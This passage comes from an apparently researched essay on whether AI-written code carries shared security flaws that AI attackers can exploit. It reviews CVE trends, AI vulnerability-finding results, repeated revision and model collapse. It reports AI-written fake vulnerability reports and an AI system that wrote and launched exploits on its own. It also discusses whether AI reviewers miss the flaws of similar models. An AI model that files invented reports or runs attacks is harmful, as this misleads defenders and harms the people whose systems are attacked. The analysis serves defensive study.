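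The reports still entered the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which rated the SQLite ones critical. The software company Red Hat briefly gave one of them the maximum severity score of 10, although SQLite's developers had added the supposedly vulnerable function a year after the version listed as affected. JFrog believes that AI wrote the reports. According to SC Media, MITRE, which manages the CVE system, later rejected the whole batch. This apparently included the one report that contained a real bug. Coopersmith (2026) relayed the news to an open-source security mailing list in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*.

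A reported flaw can get a CVE without anyone reproducing it, so this could easily happen again. The Radar's method offers some protection because it traces repairs, and an invented flaw usually has none. But anyone who only counts CVEs could mistake a rise in AI-written reports for a rise in vulnerable code.

### Shared flaws or just more AI-written code

The Radar's monthly count rose from 6 cases in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Growing use of AI could explain most of this increase. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects with at least one AI commit, AI's share of all commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Cases grew about sixfold in two months, while AI's share of commits grew about fourfold in three. These increases shouldn't match exactly, because people usually discover a vulnerability some time after it is written. More thorough searching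 would also raise the count. The count could therefore have risen this much without AI-written code becoming less secure or its flaws becoming more alike.

The confirmed cases are also a poor sample for studying whether separate programs share flaws, because more than a quarter of them, 20 in all, come from one program, OpenClaw.

Deng and colleagues cite the clearest example of a shared flaw in deployed software, CVE-2025-48757, which covers many websites generated by Lovable. The sites' databases lacked adequate rules about which records each visitor could read, so strangers could read other people's data. The sites had different owners and purposes but shared this flaw, as the theory of correlated vulnerabilities predicts. However, this is one case from one service, and the cause may lie as much in how Lovable set up its databases as in the code the model tends to write.

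The 200 vibe-coded applications offer broader but weaker evidence. Deng and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into ten categories, and the share of applications affected ranged from 6% for the rarest category to 64% for the most common. If we expect every category to be equally common, these shares imply a correlation of about 0.13 between applications, slightly more than the 0.1 that produced such a wide spread among 1,000 programs. But access control may be easier to get wrong than other parts of an application, whoever writes the code, which is the baseline problem Jo and colleagues described. The categories are also very broad, so two applications with broken access control may need completely different attacks.

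Deng and colleagues came closer to testing recurrence by recreating the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities first appeared. They restored each project to its state before the mistake, or removed only the flawed code, and asked an agent for the same feature. The original applications came mainly from Claude Code and Lovable, but the new agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. It introduced the same or a similar vulnerability in 54 of 210 attempts (26%).

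A different model repeated the original mistake one time in four, which would be unlikely if the mistakes were rare accidents. This suggests that models from different developers tend to make the same mistake on certain tasks, as the laboratory experiments on recurrence also found. But the researchers chose only tasks that had already produced a mistake, and people would get some of those wrong too.

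The wording of the request strongly affected the rate. Asking for production-ready code cut it to 11%, while a detailed technical request raised it to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. Using the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference. Even with identical instructions, the three attempts disagreed in 22% of cases. The flaws in deployed programs therefore probably depend on how people word their requests as well as on which model they use. Users who all write short, casual requests could get more similar flaws than users whose requests vary.

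Public code provides good evidence that vulnerable AI-written software is in use and that the amount is growing. There is much less evidence that its flaws are correlated, and no study has shown that they are more correlated than flaws in human-written software. Comparing the two in public code would require reliable labels for which code is AI-written and which is human-written. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that coding agents record their authorship at each commit, since no detector can recover it afterwards.

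## Whether AI attackers are especially suited to these flaws

There is plenty of evidence that AI has become good at finding vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, which makes attacks easier no matter who wrote the code. But the proposed feedback loop requires AI attackers to find flaws in AI-written code more easily than in other code, and there is very little evidence that they do.

### How well AI finds flaws in any code

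The US defense research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems searched open-source programs for flaws without human help. Ghanem recounts that in the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities the organizers had planted and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The average cost was about $152 per task.

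Earlier agents were much weaker. On Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional security competitions, unguided agents solved only those that the first human team had solved within 11 minutes.

Planted flaws may differ from the ones programmers leave by accident. *MobileCybench* (2026) therefore checks whether an agent can break an app's security rules by any route, including through flaws the researchers didn't know about. It has 495 such checks for 13 Android apps. Five agents, built on recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, attacked the apps. Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, most of which the apps' maintainers have confirmed.

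Letting the agents read the source code raised their success rate only from 28.8% to 32.8%, so keeping it secret gave these apps little protection. But the agents could still take apart the finished app without the source code. A visitor to the shop's website never receives the program that runs on its server, so an attacker has less to work with.

The largest numbers come from Anthropic. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and partner organizations use Anthropic's models to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic has reported 23,019 findings, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck. The research group Epoch AI cites Anthropic's claim that Glasswing has found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

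Outsiders can't check most of this, because Garrity could match only 126 of the findings to published CVEs. Some of the others may be awaiting fixes, and some may turn out to be harmless. There is some outside support, though, as VulnCheck reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains widely used server software and takes part in Glasswing, has published over 170% more CVEs than before.

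Attackers don't necessarily need a specialized system to get similar results. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) wrote for Google that general-purpose models can excel at finding vulnerabilities even though they weren't built for it.

### Google's count and VulnCheck's count

Public vulnerability records have also grown quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reported that new CVEs per month doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that FIRST, an association of security teams, had raised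 its forecast for the year to about 66,000. At August's pace, the year's total would have passed that forecast in September.

This growth doesn't mean that software has become less secure. AI is uncovering flaws that were already there, and some reports describe flaws that don't exist.

Google also compared the vulnerabilities that AI had probably found with the rest. It counted how many allow *remote code execution*, where an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's computer over a network, and gave each vulnerability a risk rating.

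| | Probably found by AI | Other vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium (the remainder) | about 3% | about 3% |

Google attributes much of the difference to researchers often pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure. A search of important servers will turn up more serious flaws than a search of everything, whether a person or an AI does the searching. The comparison also misses many flaws that AI finds. Markovic (2026) points out in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that CVE records have no standard field for AI's role, and that companies that run online services often fix a flaw without requesting a CVE.

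VulnCheck's figures from July 2026 seem more reassuring. Garrity combined a list from researchers at Berkeley with his own list of vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, for a total of 1,061 found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with an overall rate of 1.4% for the first half of 2026. Garrity therefore saw no sign that attackers prefer the vulnerabilities that AI finds.

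Both results can be true because most flaws, including many serious ones, go unused. Google's 50% is based on what an attacker could do with a flaw, while VulnCheck's 1.3% is based on which flaws attackers are known to have used.

The last row of the table may also help to explain why the exploitation rates are similar. In the first eight months of 2026, Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities and rated 75 of them high risk. AI's finds are more often medium than low risk, but they are no more likely than others to be in the top few percent, where attacks are concentrated. (This explanation is weaker if Google raises a flaw's rating after attackers exploit it.)

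People who use AI to find a flaw usually report it, so the software's maintainers can publish a fix along with the CVE. That gives defenders a head start, though sometimes a short one. After an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support products, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of the announcement, and five more within seven.

Garrity's comparison could hide a real difference because the overall figure of 1.4% includes older vulnerabilities. It is the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited, 495, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. The full version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before evidence of exploitation appeared. Most of the flaws found with AI have probably not been public that long. Leaving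 out the 148 would lower the overall figure to about 1.0%.

The 1.3% is also imprecise because it is based on only 14 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so attackers may exploit vulnerabilities that AI finds somewhat more often than other vulnerabilities.

Neither percentage should be compared with Google's overall exploitation rate, 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, because Google and VulnCheck count differently. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, while VulnCheck counted 495 in six. A third of VulnCheck's cases, for example, involve content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those are WordPress plugins.

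These datasets reveal little about what attackers find for themselves. An attacker who discovers a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, so the flaws known to have been found with AI come mostly from researchers and companies. Google saw attackers exploit about 18 vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. *Zero-days*, which attackers exploit before a patch is available, rose from about 8 a month to 11 and reached 22 in August. The other exploited flaws were *n-days*, which are already public, and they nearly tripled from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks more quickly.

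None of this distinguishes AI-written code from human-written code. Attackers exploited flaws that AI had found in products including Windows and the Linux kernel, both of which are decades older than coding assistants.

### Arguments for and against a special advantage

If models repeat a small set of flaws, as the recurrence experiments suggest, an attacker knows what to look for first. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) also found AI-written code simpler and more repetitive than human-written code. Simple code should be easier for AI attackers to search, but also for anyone else, including human testers.

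Models may also be better at judging code that looks familiar. Ghanem cites an experiment in which, in about one case in six, just renaming things in a program changed GPT-4's verdict on whether the code was vulnerable. A model that relies so much on appearance might do better on code like its own, or might be more likely to judge it safe. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and may not be as easily misled.

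Another argument is that shared flaws save attackers work. Many AI-written programs are also websites that anyone can visit, like the vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues tested.

An ordinary script can check thousands of websites for the same flaw. AI would help most when the flaws are similar but not identical, so that the check has to be adapted to each site. AI could make this much less work, and the more it does so, the more plausible the feedback loop seems. AI would also help in this way against human-written websites with similar flaws, so any special advantage against AI-written programs depends on those programs being unusually alike.

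Livshits (2026) adds in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that code that passes today's checks may not withstand the models attackers have a year from now, and that some attackers may have better models than the public does. Human-written code has the same problem. A vibe-coded shop is more exposed if its owner never rechecks the code, but the added exposure comes from the lack of maintenance rather than from who wrote the code.

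Livshits also expects AI's success at finding flaws in human-written code to carry over to AI-written code. That is reasonable, but it implies only that AI would do about as well on both.

However, simple and recurring flaws should be the easiest for ordinary scanners to find. If a free tool already finds the hole in the shop's search form, AI gives an attacker little extra help, and a defender can run the same tool before the shop opens. The strength of this argument depends on the type of flaw. Static analysis tools are good at spotting SQL injection, but they tend to miss broken access control, the most common problem in Deng and colleagues' vibe-coded applications.

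Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found a much bigger gap. They asked AI models for code in security-sensitive areas, then used a mathematical solver to look for inputs that would make the code fail. In a sample of 250 programs, six ordinary scanners missed 88 of the 90 flaws the solver had confirmed. On its face, this suggests that scanners barely reduce the number of flaws in AI-written code.

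The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Most of the 90 flaws were in C programs, and many were calculations whose result is too large for the computer to store properly. For these, the solver proves that some number would cause the mistake, but not that an outsider could supply that number. Some scanners report a mistake only if they can trace a path to it from an outsider's input, so part of the gap may reflect their stricter standard. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the tool they used, which gives them an interest in showing that ordinary scanners fail.

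Attackers also have plenty of human-written flaws to choose from. A flaw in a popular product can expose thousands of systems, while a flaw in one shop's custom form exposes only that shop. An attacker with a limited budget may therefore compromise more systems by using AI to find flaws in WordPress plugins than in individual vibe-coded websites. This argument is weaker the more alike the websites' flaws are, because one attack could then work on many of them.

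### Do models miss their own mistakes?

An attacker's model might miss the flaws that a similar model tends to write if related models share blind spots, as Ghanem suggests. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that AI reviewers could miss flaws for the same reason, even though it argues for replacing human reviewers with AI.

Ghanem expresses the idea as a formula. Let $b$ be the chance that the builder leaves a flaw on a particular task, and $t$ the chance that the checker misses the flaw if it is there. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

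$$P_{\text{escape}}=E[b]\,E[t]+\mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

Here $E$ stands for an average, and the covariance is positive if the builder and the checker tend to have trouble with the same tasks.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the builder leaves a flaw 5% of the time, and the checker misses 10% of such flaws. On hard tasks, the figures are 35% and 50%. The averages are 20% and 30%, so if the builder's and checker's error rates were unrelated, a flaw would get past both on 6% of tasks. The actual figure is 9%. The checker misses 45% of the flaws the builder leaves, but would miss only 30% of flaws spread evenly over the tasks. Ghanem's ratio $\rho$ is therefore 1.5.

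The builder and the checker in the example need not be related models. A human builder who struggled with the same hard tasks would produce the same result. To show that shared training creates blind spots, researchers would have to find a higher ratio for related models than for unrelated ones.

Searching for flaws is also a different job from writing code. A model building a search form is trying to make it work, while an attacker's model is looking for a way in. Several experiments have asked models to check code that they had written themselves, and they usually noticed the flaw:

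- In Blain and Noiseux's experiment, five models recognized 70 of 89 of their own flawed programs as vulnerable (78.7%). The rates ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large, with fewer than 20 programs per model.
- In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), newer coding agents identified the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases on average.
- In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), two small and now outdated models caught 92% of the vulnerabilities in their own code.

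Models can often find flaws that they failed to avoid, which counts against the simplest version of the blind-spot argument. But a model can catch flaws just by flagging too much code. All 89 programs in Blain and Noiseux's test were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%.

These rates also can't show whether models are better or worse at finding their own flaws than other people's. Blain and Noiseux's models missed 21.3% of their own flaws, but Blain and Noiseux did not measure how many comparable flaws from elsewhere the models missed. If that rate were 10%, the models would miss their own flaws 2.1 times as often, which would support the idea of shared blind spots. If it were 40%, they would miss their own about half as often, which is the kind of advantage the loop depends on.

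*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work with reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, ten of them code, and inserted five errors into each. Claude reviewed the texts in new sessions, as did GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models. Song scored each review with F1, a measure that rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms.

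On code, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more false alarms. Across all 30 texts, GPT-5.4 scored higher (32.3% against 28.6%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One review by each found 56.7% of all the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. This could mean that Claude tends to miss certain kinds of errors that GPT-5.4 catches, or just that GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, since the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4.

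Song's experiment is only weak evidence about security blind spots, though. Claude inserted the errors on request, so it could recognize them as errors, whereas a blind spot is a mistake the model doesn't recognize. Most of the errors also had nothing to do with security, and Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against the original output.

*SPLASH* (2026) used flaws that models had made by accident. Eleven open-weight models wrote several versions of each program, and an auditor tried to pick a secure one. When the model that wrote the programs was also the auditor, 81% of the working programs it picked were secure. With one fixed auditor for all eleven, the share was 87%, compared with 74% for a random choice. The fixed auditor's higher share may not come from its being an outside auditor, because it was also much larger than some of the models, and three of the smaller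 ones were especially bad at auditing themselves.

The fixed auditor had also written some of the programs. Leaving those out did not change its success rate, but they seem to have made up only about 7% of the cases, so leaving them out could hardly have changed the average. The unchanged rate is therefore only weak evidence that the auditor did as well on its own programs as on the others.

None of these experiments settles whether AI attackers have a special advantage. The basic comparison between human and AI code is also missing. In September 2026, *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities, still listed as an open question whether detectors trained on human-written code work as well on AI-written code.

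My best guess is that AI attackers find flaws in AI-written code about as easily as similar flaws in human-written code. A good test would compare accidental flaws in both kinds of code, matched by flaw type and program size. It should include attacking models from several developers, human testers, and ordinary scanners. If all of them found flaws more easily in AI-written code, attackers would benefit, but AI attackers would not be especially suited to those flaws.

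### Attacks on record

In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case in which Google believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day attack. A criminal group planned to use it widely against a popular open-source administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google is highly confident that AI helped find and exploit the flaw. The group's errors probably hindered the plan, and the maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

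By November, attackers had automated more of the work. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found an AI system that wrote and launched attacks without a person involved. The system exploited flaws that already had fixes, so the case is evidence that AI can automate attacks more than that it can discover new flaws. Arghire (2026) adds in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that government-backed groups and criminals are increasingly using AI in their operations.

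These reports confirm that AI attackers exist, but none of them identifies the vulnerable code as AI-written. In the BeyondTrust case, AI found the flaw for defenders, but the accounts of the attacks don't establish that AI wrote the code or that the attackers used AI.

The closest case may be OpenClaw, an AI assistant whose developers seem to have relied heavily on vibe coding. VulnCheck lists it among the products in which attackers exploited a vulnerability that someone had found with AI. But VulnCheck doesn't identify who or what wrote the flawed code, or whether the attackers used AI themselves.

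Google counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, and VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 28 vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of the year. Those figures cover tools for building models and managing agents, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so they don't measure flaws in AI-written software specifically.

So none of these documented attacks involved AI exploiting a flaw known to be AI-written. That is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because to identify one, an investigator would have to establish both who wrote the code and how the attacker found the flaw. Coding assistants often leave no signature, attackers hide their methods, and a victim like the owner of the vibe-coded shop might never learn of the break-in.

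## Whether the loop reinforces itself or corrects itself

The loop reinforces itself only if insecure code makes later code less secure. A model might copy flaws from the project it is working on, add flaws while revising existing code, or learn them from AI-written code in its training data. Experiments have found little sign of copying and mixed results for revision, and nobody seems to have measured how training on AI-written code affects security. AI also helps defenders find flaws, but so far it finds them much faster than maintainers fix them.

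### Copying flaws from the surrounding code

A coding assistant usually reads part of a project before adding to it. If the shop's program already pastes visitors' text into its database commands, the assistant might treat that as the project's normal style and write the next form the same way.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether models write more vulnerable code after seeing vulnerable code. They used 200 short C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities from 75 weakness classes. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, received the same instructions and wrote new code after seeing either the vulnerable function or its repaired version. The baseline rate of vulnerable code was 45%. Seeing the vulnerable version raised it by 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

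The test could have missed a moderate effect. With 200 functions in each group, the result for any one model could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The published figures are also somewhat inconsistent. Across the six models, 287 vulnerabilities appeared only after a model saw the vulnerable version, and about 187 only after it saw the repaired one. Wu and colleagues treat these counts as symmetrical, but the counts imply a gap of about eight percentage points, which is larger than the increase reported for any model.

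Even so, copying on this scale would not make a project steadily worse. Suppose the largest reported increase is real and amounts to 5.5 points. If a share $x$ of a project's functions is vulnerable, and the model sees one of them each time it writes a new one, the share settles where

$$x = 0.45 + 0.055\,x$$

Copying would raise the vulnerable share from 45% to about 47.6%, where it would level off. An increase of 15 points, roughly the most that the test could have missed, would bring the share to 53%.

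But a real project gives a model much more than one short example. In the 32-model study, most Python answers on one task used an unsafe loader because the unfinished file had already imported it. Existing code may therefore do more harm by making unsafe tools available than by setting an insecure style. An experiment on whole projects that differ only in how securely people wrote them would test both effects.

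### Revising the same code again and again

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row, with nobody correcting the code in between. They did this separately for four kinds of request (for speed, for new features, for better security, or simply for improvement), which produced 400 revised programs.

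The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to the most vulnerabilities, 158 in total. Even requests for better security, which led to the fewest, resulted in 38. The main result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The programs began with no critical vulnerabilities, so this figure must compare two later points.

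Starting with clean code makes a decline in security almost inevitable, because the number of known flaws can only go up. Shukla and colleagues had no human group for comparison, and people who added ten rounds of features to a clean program would probably introduce some flaws too.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test on 24 programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the revision sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. For three other models, they counted only high and critical vulnerabilities, and the share was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because the counting rules differ, these figures don't establish that the three models are safer than GPT-4o. However, the average number of vulnerabilities per program hardly changed with any of the three, and fell slightly with two, because the sequences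 that improved roughly made up for those that got worse.

Some of the detailed results don't match the stated design. With 16 sequences for each type of program, one bad sequence would give a rate of 6.2%, but the rates for Claude include 2.2% and 2.5%.

Scanners can also miss it when a revision removes a protection. In one case, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanners raised no warning, because a missing check doesn't match any insecure pattern. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 look for lost protections like this, and it found more at the end than at the start in 12.5% of GPT-5-Nano's sequences. When a scanner rejected every revision that raised a new warning, the share was 20.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encourages the model to make bigger changes. But these percentages could represent as few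 as 6 and 10 sequences out of 48, so the difference could easily be chance.

Revision works better when the code starts out flawed and a tool points out what is wrong. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) covers 5,968 cases in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote configuration files for cloud services, then revised them up to five times using error messages from a scanner. The share of security checks that passed rose from 73% to about 83%. In 13.8% of cases, a revision broke at least one check that had previously passed. The figure is 3.3% if ambiguous cases, in which a check passed for one part of the configuration and failed for another, are excluded.

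*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested a single round of repair on Python programs written by four Claude models. Advice from a separate AI reviewer cut the number of scanner findings by 42%. Advice that also included the scanners' findings cut it by 57%, but the same scanners were used to measure the result, so some of that gain may come from code that avoids their warnings without being more secure. Depending on the model and the kind of advice, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced at least one new type of finding.

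A simple model explains how revision can make clean code worse and flawed code better. Suppose each round adds $a$ new flaws on average and removes a fraction $q$ of the existing ones. If $F_t$ is the number of flaws after round $t$, then

$$F_{t+1}=(1-q)F_t+a$$

and the number settles at $a/q$, at least while the program stays about the same size. With 0.2 new flaws per round and 10% of the old ones removed, that level is two. A clean program climbs toward two flaws, while a program with five falls toward two. A scanner helps by raising $q$. If each round removed 40% of the flaws, the level would be 0.5.

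The rise in Shukla and colleagues' experiment seems to slow in the later rounds, which fits this model. Repeated revision might therefore lower carefully reviewed code to the AI's usual standard without making it worse indefinitely.

### Training on AI-written code

Models write flaws that are common in public code. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examined a flaw in many GitHub projects that lets visitors read files outside the folder the owner meant to share. Popular chatbots reproduced it in 76 of 80 answers when the request didn't mention security, and in 56 of 80 when they were asked for secure code. Blain and Noiseux similarly suspect that models leave out a safety check on memory sizes because most public C code leaves it out.

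Training on AI-written code could exaggerate habits like these. When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare patterns tend to disappear, because each generation produces too few examples of them for the next one to learn from. Researchers call the resulting decline *model collapse*.

Model collapse could make generated code more or less secure, depending on whether safe or unsafe code is more common at the start. Suppose 60% of the search forms in the training data are unsafe, which is odds of 3 to 2, and each new model squares those odds in the code it writes. The unsafe share would rise to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If it started at 40%, it would fall to 31%, then 16%, then 4%. Models already avoid SQL injection most of the time, so collapse might make it rarer. Log injection could become even harder to eliminate, since nearly all working answers already contain it.

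Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, measured how collapse affects whether code works. They trained four small code models for five rounds, each on programs it had just written, with no new human code. Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate on HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval benchmark, fell from 37% to 4%. It fell less, to 10%, when the researchers kept only programs that compiled, and to 12% when the model chose which of its own programs to keep. All four models ended up worse than they began, whatever the filter.

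Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model. Their results support this only weakly, because a model's own choices did better than the outside filters on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. The outside filters were also crude, since they checked whether a program compiled, or how long and repetitive it was, but not whether it gave the right answers.

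The theory behind their conclusion is sounder. If a share $s$ of the candidate programs is unsafe, and a filter rejects a fraction $d$ of the unsafe ones and none of the safe ones, the unsafe share of what remains is

$$\frac{s(1-d)}{1-sd}$$

A filter that catches half of the unsafe programs would cut their share from 40% to 25%. If the filter has the same blind spot as the model, it catches none of them ($d=0$) and the share stays at 40%. Song and colleagues prove a more general version: if a reviewer accepts at the same rate everything a model is likely to write, training proceeds as if there were no reviewer.

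Developers of large models don't have to discard human code as this experiment did. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes studies in which performance held up or improved when each generation kept the original data and added AI-generated data. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a theoretical paper, finds that the harm can persist even when AI-generated data is a small fraction of the total. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that careful selection can reduce the harm or even turn it into a benefit, though it also notes that nobody can be certain where any one example came from. The same uncertainty applies to AI-written code on GitHub that isn't labeled as such.

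None of these studies counted vulnerabilities. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) trained a small code model on its own output for ten generations and found that the output drifted further and further from the original code. The researchers warned that this could introduce vulnerabilities, but they didn't test for them.

An experiment with human-written code comes closer. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) used a scanner to flag and remove 6% of about 114,000 Python functions, then trained one small model on the full set and another on the filtered set. When asked for code to look up a user in a database, the model trained on the full set pasted the username into the command, while the other kept it separate, as in the two versions of the shop's form. But this was one of only five requests, most of the other answers were too broken to judge, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

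So far, newer models have mostly written more secure code, even as AI-written code has accumulated in public repositories. But Surikov's scanners found 1.44 problems per first draft from Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 1.09 from the older Sonnet 4.6. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) also reported higher vulnerability rates for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5-turbo, but warned that much else had changed between the two.

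One of those other changes could be training unrelated to code. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, further training on harmless online comments increased the vulnerabilities in two models' code by 16%, although the code worked as well as before. If a new version of a model writes less secure code than the previous one, that is therefore poor evidence that AI-written training data is the cause. The overall improvement counts against a large harmful effect, but it could mask a small one.

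### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

The same AI abilities that help attackers find flaws let defenders find them first. Each fix also leaves a flawed and a repaired version of the same program, which developers could use to train later models. A maintainer's fix is better evidence of a flaw than a scanner's warning, so training on these pairs might improve models more than filtering out code that scanners flag. Both benefits depend on people fixing the flaws that AI finds.

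Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the most detailed figures. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software, just over a quarter, as high or critical severity. By May 2026, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

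Progress after that point has been much slower. The table compares the May 22 numbers from Anthropic's public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, with a count VulnCheck took from Anthropic's records about five months into the project.

| | May 22, 2026 | About five months in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,545 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 |
| Reported, not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 2,096 |

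(The last row for May may include some reports that Anthropic later withdrew. The later figure leaves out 247 withdrawn or duplicate reports.)

The backlog is growing, as maintainers received about nine new reports for every additional fix between the two counts. The 0.8% fix rate that VulnCheck emphasizes covers all findings, most of which haven't reached a maintainer yet. Of the reports that still stand, about 9% are known to be fixed, up from 6% in May. Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic, and maintainers have had little time to act on the newest reports.

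Assessing a vulnerability report is often harder than writing the fix. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. He ended its rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026, after a flood of invented ones. Stenberg (2026) explained in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that by October the reports were mostly good, but each took hours or even days to assess. Many described ordinary bugs that posed no security risk, and few came with a fix. Once he confirmed a vulnerability, fixing it was usually quick.

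Stenberg also receives duplicate reports, because several people run the same AI tools on the same code. These waste his time, but they are a reason to deal with the flaws quickly. If two defenders find the same flaw independently, an attacker with similar tools could probably find it too.

Sorting the findings before they reach maintainers would help, although the bugs would still have to be fixed. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft narrowed thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

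More scanning can't solve a shortage of people to act on the results, and maintainers have other work too, some of it created by AI. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI contributions hit large projects hardest, and that those projects' maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. Many projects also lack reliable funding for upkeep (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

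### Slow updates and software nobody maintains

A fix protects users only once it reaches the version they run. Projects sometimes repair a flaw in their main code but leave it in an older version that people still use. Finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy, according to *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). An attacker can read the public fix and use the flaw against anyone running the older version.

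The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn even small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. He concludes that projects need to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). If attackers need four days to exploit a flaw and users install the fix after 30, the users are exposed for 26 days. If attackers need only one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, but it falls to nine if users also install the fix after ten. Faster updates could therefore make up for faster attacks, but only in software that people keep updating.

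Suppose 100 programs with a flaw go online every month, and 20 of them have nobody to maintain them. If the owners of the other 80 fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, the number of maintained programs with a flaw settles at 800, where 80 are fixed and 80 are added each month. The unmaintained group grows by 20 a month and overtakes the maintained one after 40 months. If AI doubled the rate of repair, the maintained group would shrink to 400, but the unmaintained one would keep growing until its programs went offline.

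The long-run outcome depends heavily on what share of AI-written programs is unmaintained, which nobody seems to have measured. Vibe coding probably raises that share, since it lets people build software they can't repair themselves. Where software does have maintainers, vibe coding may add to their work. According to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a Linux Foundation report found that AI coding tools increase both security debt (known but unfixed problems) and the work of updating components.

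Glasswing's published figures cover 281 open-source projects as of May, which would not include a custom website like the shop's. A company that hosts such websites could scan them and fix common flaws without waiting for each owner to act, but it would risk breaking sites that people depend on.

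## Whether coding assistants should be trained to reduce attack surface

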